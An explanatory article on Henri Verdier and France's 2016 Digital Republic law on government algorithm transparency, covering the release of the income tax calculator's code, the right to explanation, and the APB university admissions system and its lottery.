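# Henri Verdier and the Transparency of Government Algorithms in France

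## Verdier's role and what the 2016 law requires

Henri Verdier, born in Toulouse in 1968, is a French internet entrepreneur and public official. He ran the data-mining start-up MFG Labs and chaired Cap Digital, a cluster of digital businesses in the Paris region, before he entered government in January 2013 as head of Etalab, the office for open data and open government. A decree of 16 September 2014 created the post of *administrateur général des données*, the state's chief data officer, which Verdier was the first to hold. A year later he took over DINSIC, the state's interministerial digital directorate, which included Etalab. He left in 2018 to become ambassador for digital affairs, served until 2025, and now heads the Inria Foundation, an offshoot of the national computer science institute.

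Verdier was at Etalab and DINSIC while the Digital Republic law, Law no. 2016-1321 of 7 October 2016, was being made. The law made France one of the first countries to give citizens a legal right to the source code and logic of government algorithms. Axelle Lemaire, the minister for digital affairs, was responsible for the bill. In *La donnée comme infrastructure essentielle*, his second report as chief data officer (Administrateur général des données), Verdier wrote only that he had helped prepare it. He had started as chief data officer with a team of four.

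### Verdier's case for openness

*Les données au service de la transformation de l'action publique* (2015), Verdier's first annual report as Administrateur général des données, mostly argues for using more data rather than for transparency. One example is a model that his team built with the interior ministry's technology service to predict car thefts in the Oise, a department north of Paris, from more than 600 variables. The team estimated that patrols sent each day to the riskiest tenth of neighbourhoods would have covered over half of the thefts in the last five months of 2014.

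Verdier granted that the growing place of algorithms can cause worry, and he asked for "independent counter-powers" and for transparency about aims and results. He argued that Parliament had built the main privacy safeguards in 1978 and that others would probably be needed in 2016, on the ethics of algorithms and the openness of public decisions. He also foresaw a dispute that releasing code cannot settle, over how much an optimising algorithm should weigh one person's interest against everyone else's. By the second report, published in 2018, he had also called for consistency between the law and the software that applies it, using the English slogan "Code is Law", and warned that it is not always possible to fully explain systems that learn from data.

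Verdier made the democratic argument most plainly in his evidence to the National Assembly's finance committee on 13 February 2018, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Auditions sur la transformation publique et la modernisation numérique de l'État* (2018). He told the deputies that every citizen has the right to demand an account from any public official and to follow the base, rate and use of a tax. His phrasing is close to articles 14 and 15 of the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man. The argument extends easily to the program that computes the tax, though Verdier did not say so explicitly that day.

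At the same hearing, Verdier also opposed voting machines in ordinary elections, because even a nearly illiterate voter can watch a ballot box and see that nobody has rigged it, without having to trust an expert. Published source code doesn't offer the same assurance, since most citizens would have to rely on someone who can read it. He also recalled overhearing a young man in the metro. The man's adviser had supported his request for two training courses, but the job centre's computer had turned it down because the courses overlapped by two hours. Verdier was saddened that everyone seemed resigned, and he concluded that the official at the counter must always be able to override the system, a power that the law's articles on algorithms do not contain.

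These views were part of a larger programme that Verdier called the state as a platform, after *Government as a Platform*, an essay by the American technology publisher Tim O'Reilly. Ministries had built large closed systems for their own use, and Verdier wanted them to build small modules that other ministries, local authorities and outside developers could reuse. His examples to the Assemblée nationale included FranceConnect, a single login that three million people already used on 300 sites, and a service that passes company records between administrations and spared firms from submitting 15 million documents a year. He also made a sovereignty argument, citing a popular road information site run by the Savoie prefecture that had gone down just before the Christmas holidays because it had exceeded the 25,000 daily requests that Google's terms allowed.

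Tréguer, a French researcher on the politics of the internet, criticises the programme as a new form of neoliberal reform. He counts the 2017 book that Verdier wrote with Pierre Pezziardi among the works of reformers who rely on "corporate hackers" and disruptive innovation to change bureaucracies from within. *Theatres of algorithmic transparency* (Cellard, 2020), a doctoral thesis based partly on fieldwork at Etalab in 2018, deals more directly with algorithms. Cellard calls O'Reilly the office's guru, credits Verdier with bringing in his ideas, and complains that Etalab performed transparency as a kind of innovation while citizens were demanding it as a duty. The best evidence for this is that an Etalab adviser looked for algorithms in the allocation of nursery places, which was not publicly controversial. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an office that searches for opaque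 procedures before anyone has complained may simply be doing its job.

### Code, rules, data and the explanation of a decision

Much of the confusion about transparent algorithms comes from conflating four things. The *rules* are the criteria and weights by which a body reaches a result. They don't require a computer. *Les algorithmes publics*, Etalab's guide for civil servants, counts even a paper scoring grid as an algorithm. The *source code* is the human-readable text from which programmers build the software that applies the rules. The *data* are the facts about people used as input. The *explanation of a decision* links the other three for one person by showing how the rules, applied to the facts about them, gave their result.

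A public body can release any one of these and withhold the rest. Code without data shows how a system would treat a hypothetical person. If only the rules are released, the public can't check whether the program follows them, and it may not follow them exactly. Verdier told the deputies that the finance ministry works with seventeen definitions of a company's turnover, so programmers must write out a string of overlapping sub-cases. At a debate in January 2017, reported in *Événement de lancement du cycle de débats publics sur les enjeux éthiques* (2017) from CNIL, the French data protection authority, the sociologist Dominique Cardon argued that seeing code doesn't mean understanding it, even for the people who write it, and that the public needs to know what goes in, what comes out and what the system is for. That is a fair objection to a law about source code alone, but the French law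 covers more.

### How a citizen asks for a document

The Digital Republic law built on a right of access to administrative documents that dates from an act of 17 July 1978. Anyone may request such a document, meaning anything a public body produces or receives in its public service mission, without giving a reason. If the body refuses or does not reply within a month, the applicant has two months to ask CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, for an opinion on whether the body should release the document. The applicant must do this before going to court.

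CADA's opinion is not binding, because the statute made CADA an adviser. The public body decides, and only an administrative court can annul a refusal and order release. The opinion still matters, because a body that ignores it may have to defend itself before a judge. Verdier told the deputies that he had received a CADA request that same week and had asked his staff to study it and assess any risk to the state.

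### What the law added

The new provisions are in the CRPA, the code on relations between the public and the administration. Article 2 of the law adds source code to the CRPA's list of examples of administrative documents, so anyone may ask for a program, whether or not it has ever been used to make a decision about them. In *Logiciel libre*, the law firm CMS attributes the change to legal rules so numerous and complex that administrations rely on algorithms to apply them, for instance to calculate social benefits. CMS describes Article 2 as covering only free software, but the wording in the CRPA has no such limit. Article 16 is softer, asking administrations to encourage free software and open formats, according to France's plan for the Open Government Partnership, an international grouping of governments.

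Article 4 created article L311-3-1 of the CRPA, which concerns individual decisions, that is, decisions about a named person or organisation. A decision that a public body bases on an algorithm must carry an explicit mention of the fact. On request, the body must then give the person the rules and the main features of how it applied them. This is the right to explanation. A decree of 14 March 2017, in force since 1 September of that year, fills in the detail. The mention must state the purpose of the processing, the right to learn more and how to use that right. The person may then demand, in an intelligible form:

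- the degree to which the algorithm contributed to the decision, and in what way;
- the data it processed and where they came from;
- the parameters and, where there are any, their weights, as applied to the person's own situation;
- the operations it carried out.

Article 6 created article L312-1-3, under which public bodies must publish online the rules of the main algorithms behind their individual decisions. Only this duty has a size threshold, which Etalab puts at more than 50 full-time staff and, for local authorities, more than 3,500 inhabitants. Smaller bodies must still give people the mention and the explanation. Odap, a group that keeps an inventory of public algorithms, has told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that opacity persists despite the law. Article 6 also replaced access on request with publication by default for administrative documents generally. According to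 the second report of the Administrateur général des données, this applied from 7 April 2017 to documents already released to someone, from 7 October 2017 to those in a body's register of public information, and from 7 October 2018 to regularly updated databases.

The law's scope is broad in some respects and narrow in others. It covers software that only sorts files for people to decide on, and it applies to decisions about organisations as well as individuals. Etalab, for example, includes the formula for the state's grants to local authorities. CADA has also interpreted the scope broadly. Cellard cites opinions in which it treats a decision tree for sending out firefighters and ambulances, and a grid for scoring pupils who apply to a selective school, as algorithms.

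Yet the law exempts algorithms protected by certain kinds of secrecy, including those covering defence, foreign policy, public security, the security of information systems, and the investigation and prevention of offences. The last of these covers the program that the DGFiP, the tax administration, uses to select returns to check for fraud. The law also doesn't cover tools that make no decisions, such as a job-centre site that suggests employers to approach. It probably wouldn't have covered Verdier's own car-theft model either, because a map of where to send patrols doesn't name anyone.

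Parliament later made fully automated decisions void if they lack the explicit mention, with effect from 1 July 2020. The body responsible for such a decision must also understand its algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it processed the person's case. Etalab infers that machine learning nobody can explain may be used only to aid a human decision-maker. But by Etalab's own account the right to explanation also covers decision aids, so an office that relied on an unexplainable score would still have to tell people the score's parameters and their weights.

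### Comparison with the GDPR

*Ethique et responsabilité des algorithmes publics* (2019), a study for Etalab by ENA, the school that then trained France's senior civil servants, traces the first French rules on algorithms to the data protection act of 6 January 1978 and calls the newer ones particularly ambitious. The comparison below draws mainly on Cellard, who adapted it from the bill's impact study. The last column covers the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

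| | Act of 6 January 1978, article 39 | Digital Republic law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Natural persons | Natural persons and organisations | Natural persons |
| Which processing | Automated processing of personal data | Any algorithm behind an individual decision, including decision aids | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects |
| What they can obtain | Information to know and contest the logic | The rules and main features of their application | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and expected consequences |
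| Whose algorithms | Public and private | Bodies with a public service mission | Public and private |

The second row matters most because many administrative algorithms rank or score, and a committee then signs the decision, which on a plain reading takes them outside the GDPR's rule. The gap has narrowed since Cellard wrote. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it draws strongly on it. The French law applies whatever the degree of human involvement, so citizens don't have to argue that point.

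### An invented example: a refused nursery place

A training presentation by Etalab describes a town that ranks requests for nursery places by a grid of criteria, while a commission under an elected official takes the final decision. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that the town has 20,000 inhabitants, 300 employees, 60 places and 140 applications. One family's file looks like this:

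| Criterion | Points available | This family |
|---|---|---|
| Every parent in the home works or studies | 30 | 30 |
| Disability in the household | 25 | 0 |
| Single parent | 20 | 0 |
| Low income | 15 | 15 |
| Brother or sister already at the nursery | 10 | 0 |
| Months on the waiting list (1 point each, at most 12) | 12 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **52** |

The last family to get a place had 55 points. The commission follows the ranking and refuses.

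The town is above both thresholds, so the grid should already be on its website. A village of 2,000 people could leave it off. In the refusal letter, the town must state that an algorithm ranked the applications and that the parents can ask for more information, and explain how to do so.

If the parents ask, the town must explain that the software ranked the files and the commission made the decision (degree of contribution). It must also tell them that the income figure came from the family benefits office and the sibling entry from the nursery's own register (data and sources), which criteria it applied to the family and how many points each carried (parameters and weights), and that 30 + 15 + 7 made 52 (operations). The parents can then see that they received zero points instead of ten for having another child at the nursery. Their older daughter attends, but the register lists her under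 another surname. Correcting the error raises their score to 62.

Anyone in the town could have asked for the grid and the source code, but neither would have revealed the mistake, because the rules and the program were both sound. The right to explanation also has limits here. The four items concern the family's own case, and it is arguable whether they include the 55 points that the last successful family had. Without that figure, the parents cannot tell that ten points would have changed the result. A missing mention would not have made the refusal void under the 2020 rule either, because a commission made the decision.

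### Who drafted what, and the role of APB

The right to explanation and the source code clause came from different people. Etalab's chief lawyer wrote the first draft of the right to explanation, according to Cellard, who gives the office's staff pseudonyms. The lawyer told Cellard that it was a reaction to past wrongdoing, namely the controversy over Admission Post-Bac (APB), the national system that allocated places in higher education until 2017.

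The dates fit this account only loosely. In a September 2014 study, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had already proposed that anyone who bases decisions on an algorithm should disclose the personal data it uses and its general reasoning. The government later said, in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, that the Digital Republic law was one of the places where it had acted on that study. Verdier, in the December 2015 report of the Administrateur général des données, wrote that the principle of transparency had entered the bill after the public consultation. The impact study, dated 9 December 2015, gives the more technical reason that article 39 of the 1978 data protection act did not provide people with complete information. The dispute over access to APB's code did not reach CADA until 2016.

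None of this shows that the lawyer misremembered. Complaints about APB predated the request for its code, and the decree that spelled out the four items came in 2017, at the height of the dispute. The official reasons also deserve some suspicion, because governments write the impact studies for their own bills, and Verdier told the deputies in 2018 that the way they do it "is not serious". Cellard adds that the law had to make up for the limits of the GDPR, but the EU adopted that regulation only in April 2016, so the law's drafters could have worked only from drafts of it. APB most likely added urgency to an idea that was already in the bill, and later provided a good story about it.

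The source code clause has a clearer origin. Belot (2016), the National Assembly's rapporteur on the bill, proposed it in *Amendement n° CL534* on 12 January 2016, and the committee adopted it. Belot gave two reasons. The economist Thomas Piketty had been forced to build his own simulator to study the fairness of French taxes because he could not get the finance ministry's algorithms. And on 8 January 2015, CADA had found that the source code of a DGFiP program was an administrative document. The amendment put CADA's reading, which the DGFiP had been free to disregard, into statute.

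## The tax calculators: releasing code and explaining a bill

The CADA opinion behind Belot's amendment began with a request from inside Verdier's office. In May and June 2014 an economics student from the École normale supérieure and the Paris School of Economics had a short contract at Etalab to work on OpenFisca, a free program that simulates French taxes and benefits. Adding the income tax to OpenFisca meant turning the legislation into code by hand, and the DGFiP already had a program that calculated the tax. On 14 May the student e-mailed the DGFiP asking for the source code of the income tax simulator on the finance ministry's website.

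He told Cellard, who calls him César Birotteau, that the person he needed worked one floor above him at the ministry, and that he briefly thought he would have the code within a week. When nobody answered his e-mail, he went upstairs, and the conversation ended with the suggestion that a superior of both offices should decide. The public got the code almost two years later. The student eventually learned that the finance minister, Michel Sapin, had made the decision.

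### CADA's opinion and the court's judgment

The student went to CADA in November 2014. The head of the DGFiP replied that the program consisted of many files, that making them usable would take a lot of processing, and that the document should therefore count as non-existent. CADA (2015) rejected this in opinion 20144578 of 8 January, reasoning that a public body doesn't have to create a new document for an applicant but can't withhold an existing one because the applicant may struggle to use it. CADA also saw no sign that release would hamper the search for tax offences. The French free software association April welcomed the opinion and pressed for a free licence.

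The DGFiP still did not hand over the code. In March 2015 its head, Bruno Parent, warned the minister that further refusal would expose the administration to a lawsuit and make it look closed and opaque, according to *The tax authorities still refused to disclose the source code* (2016), from the French technology news site Next INpact. The government had meanwhile dropped a clause on source code from the draft of Lemaire's bill, saying that the point did not seem to need legislation, but Belot's amendment restored it.

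The student sued in June 2015, and the Tribunal administratif de Paris (2016), the city's administrative court, ruled for him on 10 March 2016. The ministry had cited EU directives on the reuse of public data, under which "document" does not cover computer programs. The court answered that those directives do not affect national rules on access. The ministry had also argued that software is never finished because it changes constantly, while the right of access covers only finished documents. The court held that each version of a program is a finished document. This holding mattered more because almost all public software changes, so the ministry's argument would have kept nearly all of it secret.

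The court ordered the ministry only to send the student the code within two months. He had also asked for versions back to 2005, for delivery to Etalab and for publication under a free licence. The court ruled these requests inadmissible because he had asked CADA only for the latest version, and because only the person who requests a document can receive it. Next INpact's *Justice* (2016) reported that the ministry had already sent him the file in early February, before the hearing, though the judgment doesn't mention it. No judge had ordered the ministry to publish the code, but by mid-March it had committed to opening it to everyone on 1 April.

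Neither the judgment nor Cellard's account of the dispute records anything Verdier did personally. His office employed the student and could use the code for OpenFisca. It then prepared the release with the DGFiP and organised the launch, as Etalab (2017) recounted in its report on APB. The ministry noticed this connection and told the court that an administration can't use the access law to obtain documents, and that the student hadn't shown he could act for the government secretariat to which Etalab then belonged.

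Cellard gives much weight to how the student presented himself. In his first requests, he mentioned his work at Etalab. In his reply to the ministry's defence, he spoke of academic research and quoted articles 14 and 15 of the Declaration of the Rights of Man, which Verdier would echo when he spoke to the deputies in 2018. The student later acknowledged to Cellard that the internship had nothing to do with his research. Cellard concludes that citizens must stage their identities like this for transparency to happen. But the law does not require applicants to give a reason. Although the student may have felt that he needed a respectable motive, the court relied on none of his reasons and ruled in his favour on the definition of a document.

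### What the DGFiP published

The code released on 1 April 2016 consists of rules written in M, the DGFiP's own language. The DGFiP created its income tax calculator in 1990 so that all its applications, from the online return to the software in local tax offices, would give the same result. *Étude formelle de l'implémentation du code des impôts* (Merigoux, Monat and Gaie, 2020) reports that the version for 2017 incomes has about 92,000 lines in 48 files and more than 4,000 variables.

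An M program is essentially a long list of formulas. Each variable has a description in French, often the label of a box on the tax form, and the formulas can appear in any order because the DGFiP's tools work out which to compute first. Outsiders could therefore read much of the code. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) gives a simplified example of a tax break that depends on the number of children. Households with three or more get 20% of the tax they owe or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger, and everyone else gets the minimum. If the minimum were €200, a household owing €3,000 would get €600 with three children and €200 with two.

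Running the code was much harder, because M follows rules that a reader wouldn't guess. It gives an empty box on the form a special value, "undefined", instead of zero. Undefined times five is undefined, but undefined plus five is five. The formula for the tax break therefore adds 0 to the number of children before testing it, so that a household that left the box blank gets €200 instead of an undefined tax break. To round a positive amount, M adds 0.50005 and cuts off the decimals, so 10.49996 becomes 11, where ordinary rounding gives 10. The DGFiP had published neither a description of these rules nor its compiler, the program that translates M into something a computer can run.

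### The #CodeImpot hackathon

Etalab and the DGFiP launched the code with a two-day hackathon, #CodeImpot, on 1 and 2 April. Participants proposed eight projects, according to *The French Tax Administration (DGFIP) holds a Hackathon*, a notice from IOTA, an international organisation of tax administrations. One team designed a tool for comparing one's return with other taxpayers' returns, and another designed a tool for teaching people how the tax builds up. *Alignement de représentations dans l'écosystème fiscal* (Schneider, 2016) presented an interface for volunteers to match the names that different sources give to the same tax concept. Etalab also reported translations of the code into other programming languages, along with new web pages and spreadsheets.

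The winners cut the computing time, but this probably mattered little to taxpayers. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko later found that the DGFiP's calculation took about 1.5 milliseconds per household, while producing the PDF summary took about 200. The translations were more useful, because they let people work with the rules outside the DGFiP's own tools. LaMalice (2016), in *L'Insee et la Drees ouvrent le code source du modèle Ines*, reported in June that the national statistics institute and the social ministry's statistics department had also released the source code of Ines, the model they use to study how taxes and benefits affect living standards.

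### How researchers found the missing parts

Merigoux and Monat, two academic computer scientists, and Gaie, who works at the DGFiP, set out to write a formal semantics of M, a mathematical definition of what every instruction does. They worked by reverse engineering, checking their guesses against the DGFiP's answers and some of its test files. They also built the first version of Mlang, an open-source compiler for M. The DGFiP then gave them 542 of its tests, each a fictitious household with the results the calculator should give, and Mlang passed 104. The researchers examined the failures and found that some necessary inputs came from another application and that the DGFiP had not yet published everything about how it runs the M code.

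The second paper, with Protzenko, explains that the released code left out the part of the calculator that decides when and how to apply the tax rules. The calculator sometimes has to run the rules several times with different inputs, for example when a return involves income from different years. M couldn't express this, and the DGFiP no longer had the expertise to extend it, so from 1995 its programmers wrote the extra logic in C, a general-purpose language. By 2020 this part, called "inter", had grown to 35,000 lines. The DGFiP kept it secret for fear that someone might exploit a flaw in it by entering malicious data on a tax return. In 2017 Etalab had written that anyone could now look into the workings of the software that sets people's income tax, but this was true only of the rules.

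Merigoux and colleagues needed more than a year to work out M's behaviour. At first they typed invented cases into the DGFiP's online simulator by hand and adjusted their definitions to fit the results. This earned them enough credibility for the DGFiP to let them into its offices, where they could read the source of the compiler and "inter" but take nothing away. They then rewrote the hidden logic in M++, a small companion language they designed. One M++ function reruns the whole calculation as if the household had no tax credits. With M++, Mlang matched the expected result on all 476 usable tests from the DGFiP's collection and on 1,267 variations the researchers had generated at random.

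This shows that Mlang's results match the DGFiP's. It doesn't show that those results follow the law, because the DGFiP's own lawyers write the tests. The researchers also didn't have the tests for tax that the DGFiP adjusts after an audit. Their findings about the calculator were technical and mostly reassuring. Its arithmetic is precise enough, since far more precise numbers passed the same tests, and no hidden values carry over from one run of the rules to the next. They also generated about 30,000 more cases by computer, and the errors these exposed were in Mlang.

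The most striking finding about the tax system came from a simplified model that Merigoux and colleagues wrote themselves, because the full M program would have been too large for the solver they used. In the first paper, they searched for households that lose nearly all of a pay rise to higher taxes and lower benefits. They found an unmarried couple with two teenagers who would keep €5.33 of an extra €250 a month. Economists and deputies might hope to make this kind of discovery with the released tax code.

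By the time of the second paper, the DGFiP had formally approved replacing its old compiler, and the researchers expected Mlang to process every French return within a few years. It is unclear whether the DGFiP has completed the switch. The 2016 release is now an archive. The government's copy of OpenFisca's repository on the code-sharing site GitHub, GouvernementFR's *calculette-impots-m-source-code*, was still online under a free licence in June 2026 but had received no new code for over nine years. A later copy, Etalab's *calculette-impots-m-source-code* (2017), was last updated in September 2020. The DGFiP had by then opened its own repository, which at the end of 2019 held the rules for incomes from 2010 to 2017. The law changes every year, so none of these older versions is enough to check a current bill.

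### The housing tax

The student had wanted a program and never asked about his own bill. A journalist, whom Cellard calls Victor d'Aiglemont, was the first to use the right to explanation, in a dispute over unfair calculations of the housing tax. That dispute raised the question of how the DGFiP had calculated a particular household's bill. The housing tax was a local tax on a home's occupants, based on the home's notional rental value and on rates that local councils voted. France abolished it for main homes in 2023.

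Etalab and the DGFiP then had to agree on what counted as the algorithm, and Cellard followed their discussions in 2018. A narrow definition would cover only the formula, while a wider one would include the records and other parts of the tax system that feed it, leaving the DGFiP with more to explain. According to Cellard, the two offices realised that they could not make the whole calculation accountable and set limits on what the public should see. They released source code, and Etalab built a simulator that let people recalculate their tax and see how it would change if their circumstances changed.

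Etalab (2018) also held a workshop on how to explain the tax. Participants proposed a notice with links explaining each step and a line telling the taxpayer, "you contributed 857 euros to your commune's budget". They also suggested that the notice name the councils and other bodies that set the rates, and show where the data came from, including the household's composition as the tax office has recorded it. This last suggestion would probably help most, because a simulator works from what the user types in and can't show that the tax office has left a child out of its records.

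Cellard argues more broadly that once the two offices had decided full accountability was impossible, they stopped treating transparency as a duty and used it to show that they were setting a good example. They advertised disclosure as an honourable achievement, for instance in a joint appearance on a web television programme, and no longer connected it with having to answer for decisions. Much of this argument is convincing. Etalab's 2017 report attributed the income tax release to a desire for transparency, education and modernisation, a generous explanation given that the ministry had lost in court three weeks before the release.

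The DGFiP should be judged by what the law requires, which is a few specific pieces of information about one person's case, rather than by full accountability. It could supply the data, rates and arithmetic behind a housing tax bill without explaining the entire tax system. If it gave less than that, it failed to meet an ordinary legal duty, and the impossibility of explaining everything does not excuse the failure. Cellard's method also shows how officials presented their disclosures better than it shows what those disclosures achieved. He worked alongside Etalab's staff as an ethnographer, designer and consultant, and he deliberately studied transparency as a performance rather than measuring it against its intended results.

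The income tax code is the better test of results, and its disclosure was more than symbolic. Outsiders discovered that part of the program was missing, reconstructed it and reproduced the official calculation. But this took specialists more than a year, and they depended on tests and office visits that the DGFiP was free to refuse. Taxpayers still could not learn from this work whether the facts on their own bills were right.

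The notices on the bills, though a simpler matter, also caused a dispute. In December 2020 the deputy Forteza observed in a written question, *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, that the DGFiP's bills still seemed to carry no explicit mention of an algorithm, more than four years after the law, and asked whether this put their validity at risk. The government replied in March 2021 that the DGFiP had published the code of its main taxes, including the housing tax, and that since 2019 it had been informing taxpayers about the algorithms when they received their bills. The government did not answer the question about validity.

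## Admission Post-Bac: the code that allocated university places

Admission Post-Bac (APB) had much less detailed rules to apply than the income tax program, which follows rules voted by Parliament, and its results mattered at least as much to the people concerned. It grew out of a website for applications to the *classes préparatoires*, selective courses that prepare students for the entrance exams of France's elite schools. In 2009 the higher education ministry extended it to almost every first-year course in the country. A team at the Institut national polytechnique de Toulouse, a public engineering institute, built and ran the software. Etalab (2017) put the number of candidates at about 850,000 a year. *Admission post-bac et accès à l’enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, puts the number of courses offered through APB in 2017 at 12,350.

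### How APB ranked candidates and made offers

Each candidate could list up to 24 courses in order of preference. Selective courses ranked their own applicants, and the *classes préparatoires* did so without seeing where each applicant had placed them. APB did not accept or reject anyone on academic merit, although many families believed it did.

Ordinary university degrees worked differently because the law did not let universities select. When one of these courses had more applicants than places, as often happened in sports science, medicine, law and psychology, APB ranked the applicants itself. The education code named three criteria: the candidate's home, family situation and preferences. *Décision n° MED-2017-053 du 30 août 2017* (2017), a formal notice to the ministry from CNIL, the data protection authority, described how the software applied them. It ranked candidates first by *académie*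 (education district), then by how high they had listed the course, then by family situation. A lottery assigned random numbers to candidates who were still tied.

A separate program turned all the rankings into offers. It derived from a method for "stable matching" that the American mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In simplified form, every course offers its places to the applicants at the top of its ranking. An applicant with several offers keeps the one highest on their own list and gives up the others. The courses then offer the freed places to the next applicants in line, and the process repeats until nothing changes. The result is stable if no applicant and course would both have preferred each other to what they got. APB sent out its first offers in early June and repeated the procedure twice by mid-July, because some applicants refused their offers and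 others accepted while hoping for something better.

### A small example

Suppose five candidates want places on three courses. A *classe préparatoire* has one place, sports science has two, and history, an open course, has room for everyone.

| Candidate | *Académie* | List, in order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Local | Classe préparatoire, sports science, history |
| Ben | Local | Sports science, history |
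| Chloé | Local | Sports science, history |
| Farid | Local | Sports science, classe préparatoire, history |
| Emma | Another | Sports science, history |

The teachers of the *classe préparatoire* rank Farid first and Ana second. APB ranks the applicants for sports science. It puts Emma last because she lives in another *académie*, and Ana fourth because she listed the course second. Ben, Chloé and Farid all listed it first and have the same family situation, so APB draws lots to rank them. In this example, the draw puts Farid first, Chloé second and Ben third.

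Farid now has offers from both sports science and the *classe préparatoire*. He keeps sports science, which he prefers, and his other place goes to Ana. Chloé gets the second place in sports science, and Ben and Emma go to history.

If the draw had come out as Chloé, Ben, Farid, then Farid would have kept the *classe préparatoire*. Ana would have ended up in history, although she took no part in the draw and had applied first to a course that doesn't use one. Her chance of ending up in history is one in three.

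Ana could have reduced the risk by lying. If she had listed sports science first and the *classe préparatoire* second, four candidates would have drawn lots for two places. She would have won a place half the time, and she would have ended up in history only if both she and Farid had lost, a one-in-six chance. A matching procedure relies on candidates' true preferences, but when a course also uses those preferences to rank candidates, some of them benefit from hiding what they want.

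On 16 November 2017, an official from the education ombudsman's office told a hearing of OPECST, Parliament's office for assessing science and technology, that some candidates had listed a selective course first and sports science second without knowing that this left them no chance of sports science. The ministry had explained the rule only in April 2017, about a month before the lists closed. Cédric Villani, a mathematician and deputy, and Gérard Longuet, a senator, led the inquiry, and *Les algorithmes au service de l'action publique* (Villani and Longuet, 2018) contains the record of the hearing.

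At the same hearing, Simon Chignard, an adviser at Etalab, gave the best available figure for the lottery. He said from memory that it affected between 3,000 and 6,000 of the 850,000 candidates, well under 1%, and added that it had still undermined trust in the whole system. The figure is rough, and it isn't clear whether it includes people in Ana's position, who lose a place because of someone else's draw.

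### Twenty pages in an envelope

In March 2016 Droits des lycéens, a secondary school pupils' rights association, asked the ministry which criteria APB used and on what legal basis. In May it went to CADA to obtain the part of the source code that ranked candidates for oversubscribed open courses. Etalab dates CADA's favourable opinion to June, but also quotes a 16 September opinion in which CADA states that APB's code is an administrative document. The ministry published a description of the general rules in June, but CADA's settled view was that describing a system's rules does not replace handing over its code.

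The code arrived in October as some 20 printed pages without documentation. In *Question N° 100134* (2016), the deputy Blein asked the government whether it planned a more modern method than paper in a stamped envelope. Blein also asked whether CADA's opinion undermined the new right to explanation, which covers only an algorithm's rules. The deputy seems to have overlooked the source code clause of the Digital Republic law, which was less than three weeks old. The government never replied, and the question lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in June 2017.

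Although the code was released on paper, developers had retyped it and put it on GitHub within hours. Within days they had made a first analysis and were asking the ministry how it treated applicants from French schools abroad. These pupils belonged to no *académie*, so the main criterion did not fit them. APB's designer, Bernard Koehret, told the November 2017 hearing that they had priority, with quotas, until 2016 and that in 2017 APB treated them like everyone else. It is unclear whether the developers' questions prompted the change, but the developers had found a real peculiarity in the rules from a fragment of badly presented code.

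The fragment contained nothing about matching. Outsiders could see how APB ranked Ben, Chloé and Farid, but not how it then made its offers.

### Etalab's study

On 1 February 2017 the secretary of state for higher education, Thierry Mandon, asked Etalab to study how the ministry could open the whole system. The study, published in April, lists six authors. Verdier, who then ran DINSIC, is not one of them, so the study's arguments are Etalab's and not necessarily his.

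The developers in Toulouse had never expected anyone else to read their code, and ten years of additions had made it complicated. Etalab spent two days with them looking for a part that was complete enough to run and that the ministry could publish each year without rewriting it. They settled on 35 files from the 2016 version: 14 in PL/SQL, a database language, which ranked candidates for open courses, and 21 in Java, which made the allocations. Etalab left out the web pages that candidates and schools used, because publishing their code might have exposed security checks written into it, and only a long audit could have ruled this out.

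The security reviewers found some bad programming practices in the 35 files but no major way to attack the system. Almost all inputs and outputs were whole numbers, which limits what an attacker can do. Etalab concluded that there was no legal or technical obstacle to publication.

Its ten recommendations called for the ministry to publish the latest code without waiting for another request, on a public platform that tracks changes, under a permissive licence, and with signed statements from the developers about who wrote it. In the longer term, the ministry should accept outside contributions and consider sharing control of the system. It should release non-identifying data, work on anonymising the rest, and create fictitious candidates so that outsiders could rerun the allocation. It should also hold a hackathon by the autumn, like the one the DGFiP had held for the tax code, and work with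 researchers on improvements.

Etalab divided the opening of the code into five stages:

1. publish the code as it stands, so that people can study it;
2. make it easy to run with free software and to use for simulations;
3. accept contributions from outside, and find the means to deal with them;
4. write future versions in the open;
5. give everyone with a stake in the system a part in governing it.

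The last stage matters most for accountability, although it has the least to do with software. A pupil or a university could learn from published code that APB favoured local candidates, but they could change this only if they had a say in the rules.

### A lottery without a rule behind it

Etalab's main finding was that, as far as it could tell, the ministry had never fully written the regulations for admission to oversubscribed courses. The education code said that the authorities should admit candidates by home, family situation and preferences, "according to the regulations" set by the minister. The software supplied the missing rules, including a lottery that no legislator had provided for.

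The gap extended beyond the lottery. Chignard pointed out at the hearing that a candidate's "home" could mean a town, a region, the distance to the nearest university or even the travel time. Lawyers can interpret such a word case by case, but programmers have to choose one definition before the program can run. APB used the *académie*, which closed many Paris courses to applicants from the nearby suburbs. This was a political decision with large effects, and few people outside the ministry knew about it.

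The ministry had a reasonable defence of the lottery. Brigitte Plateau, its director general for higher education, told the hearing that officials had no other information for ranking the candidates and thought a lottery was the fairest method left. Villani agreed that it was the only option left. But Etalab's objection holds even if the lottery was fair, because the ministry could have put it in a regulation that people could read and challenge in court.

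Etalab called openness a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for public understanding, since developers and researchers would still have to explain the code. It also said that publishing the code would not excuse the ministry from explaining its political choices, including the lottery. A plain statement of the ministry's ranking rules in 2009 would have helped most candidates more than all 35 files. Experts could then have used the files to check that the statement was true.

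The ministry did not follow the advice. The government changed in May 2017, and the hackathon planned for September never took place. Chignard told the hearing that the ministry had decided not to open the code at that stage. Koehret regretted this, and said that by November his team was too busy with the next system to do anything about it.

### The formal notice

The data protection authority came at APB from another direction. After a complaint in November 2016, CNIL inspected the Toulouse premises in March 2017, and on 30 August it gave the ministry three months to correct four breaches of the 1978 data protection act:

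- APB made decisions with legal effects on people by automated processing alone, which the act prohibited;
- the application form did not tell candidates who was using their data, for what purpose, or what rights they had;
- when candidates asked why they had failed to get a place, the ministry recited the three legal criteria and did not mention an algorithm;
- the contract with the Toulouse institute contained no clauses on data security and confidentiality.

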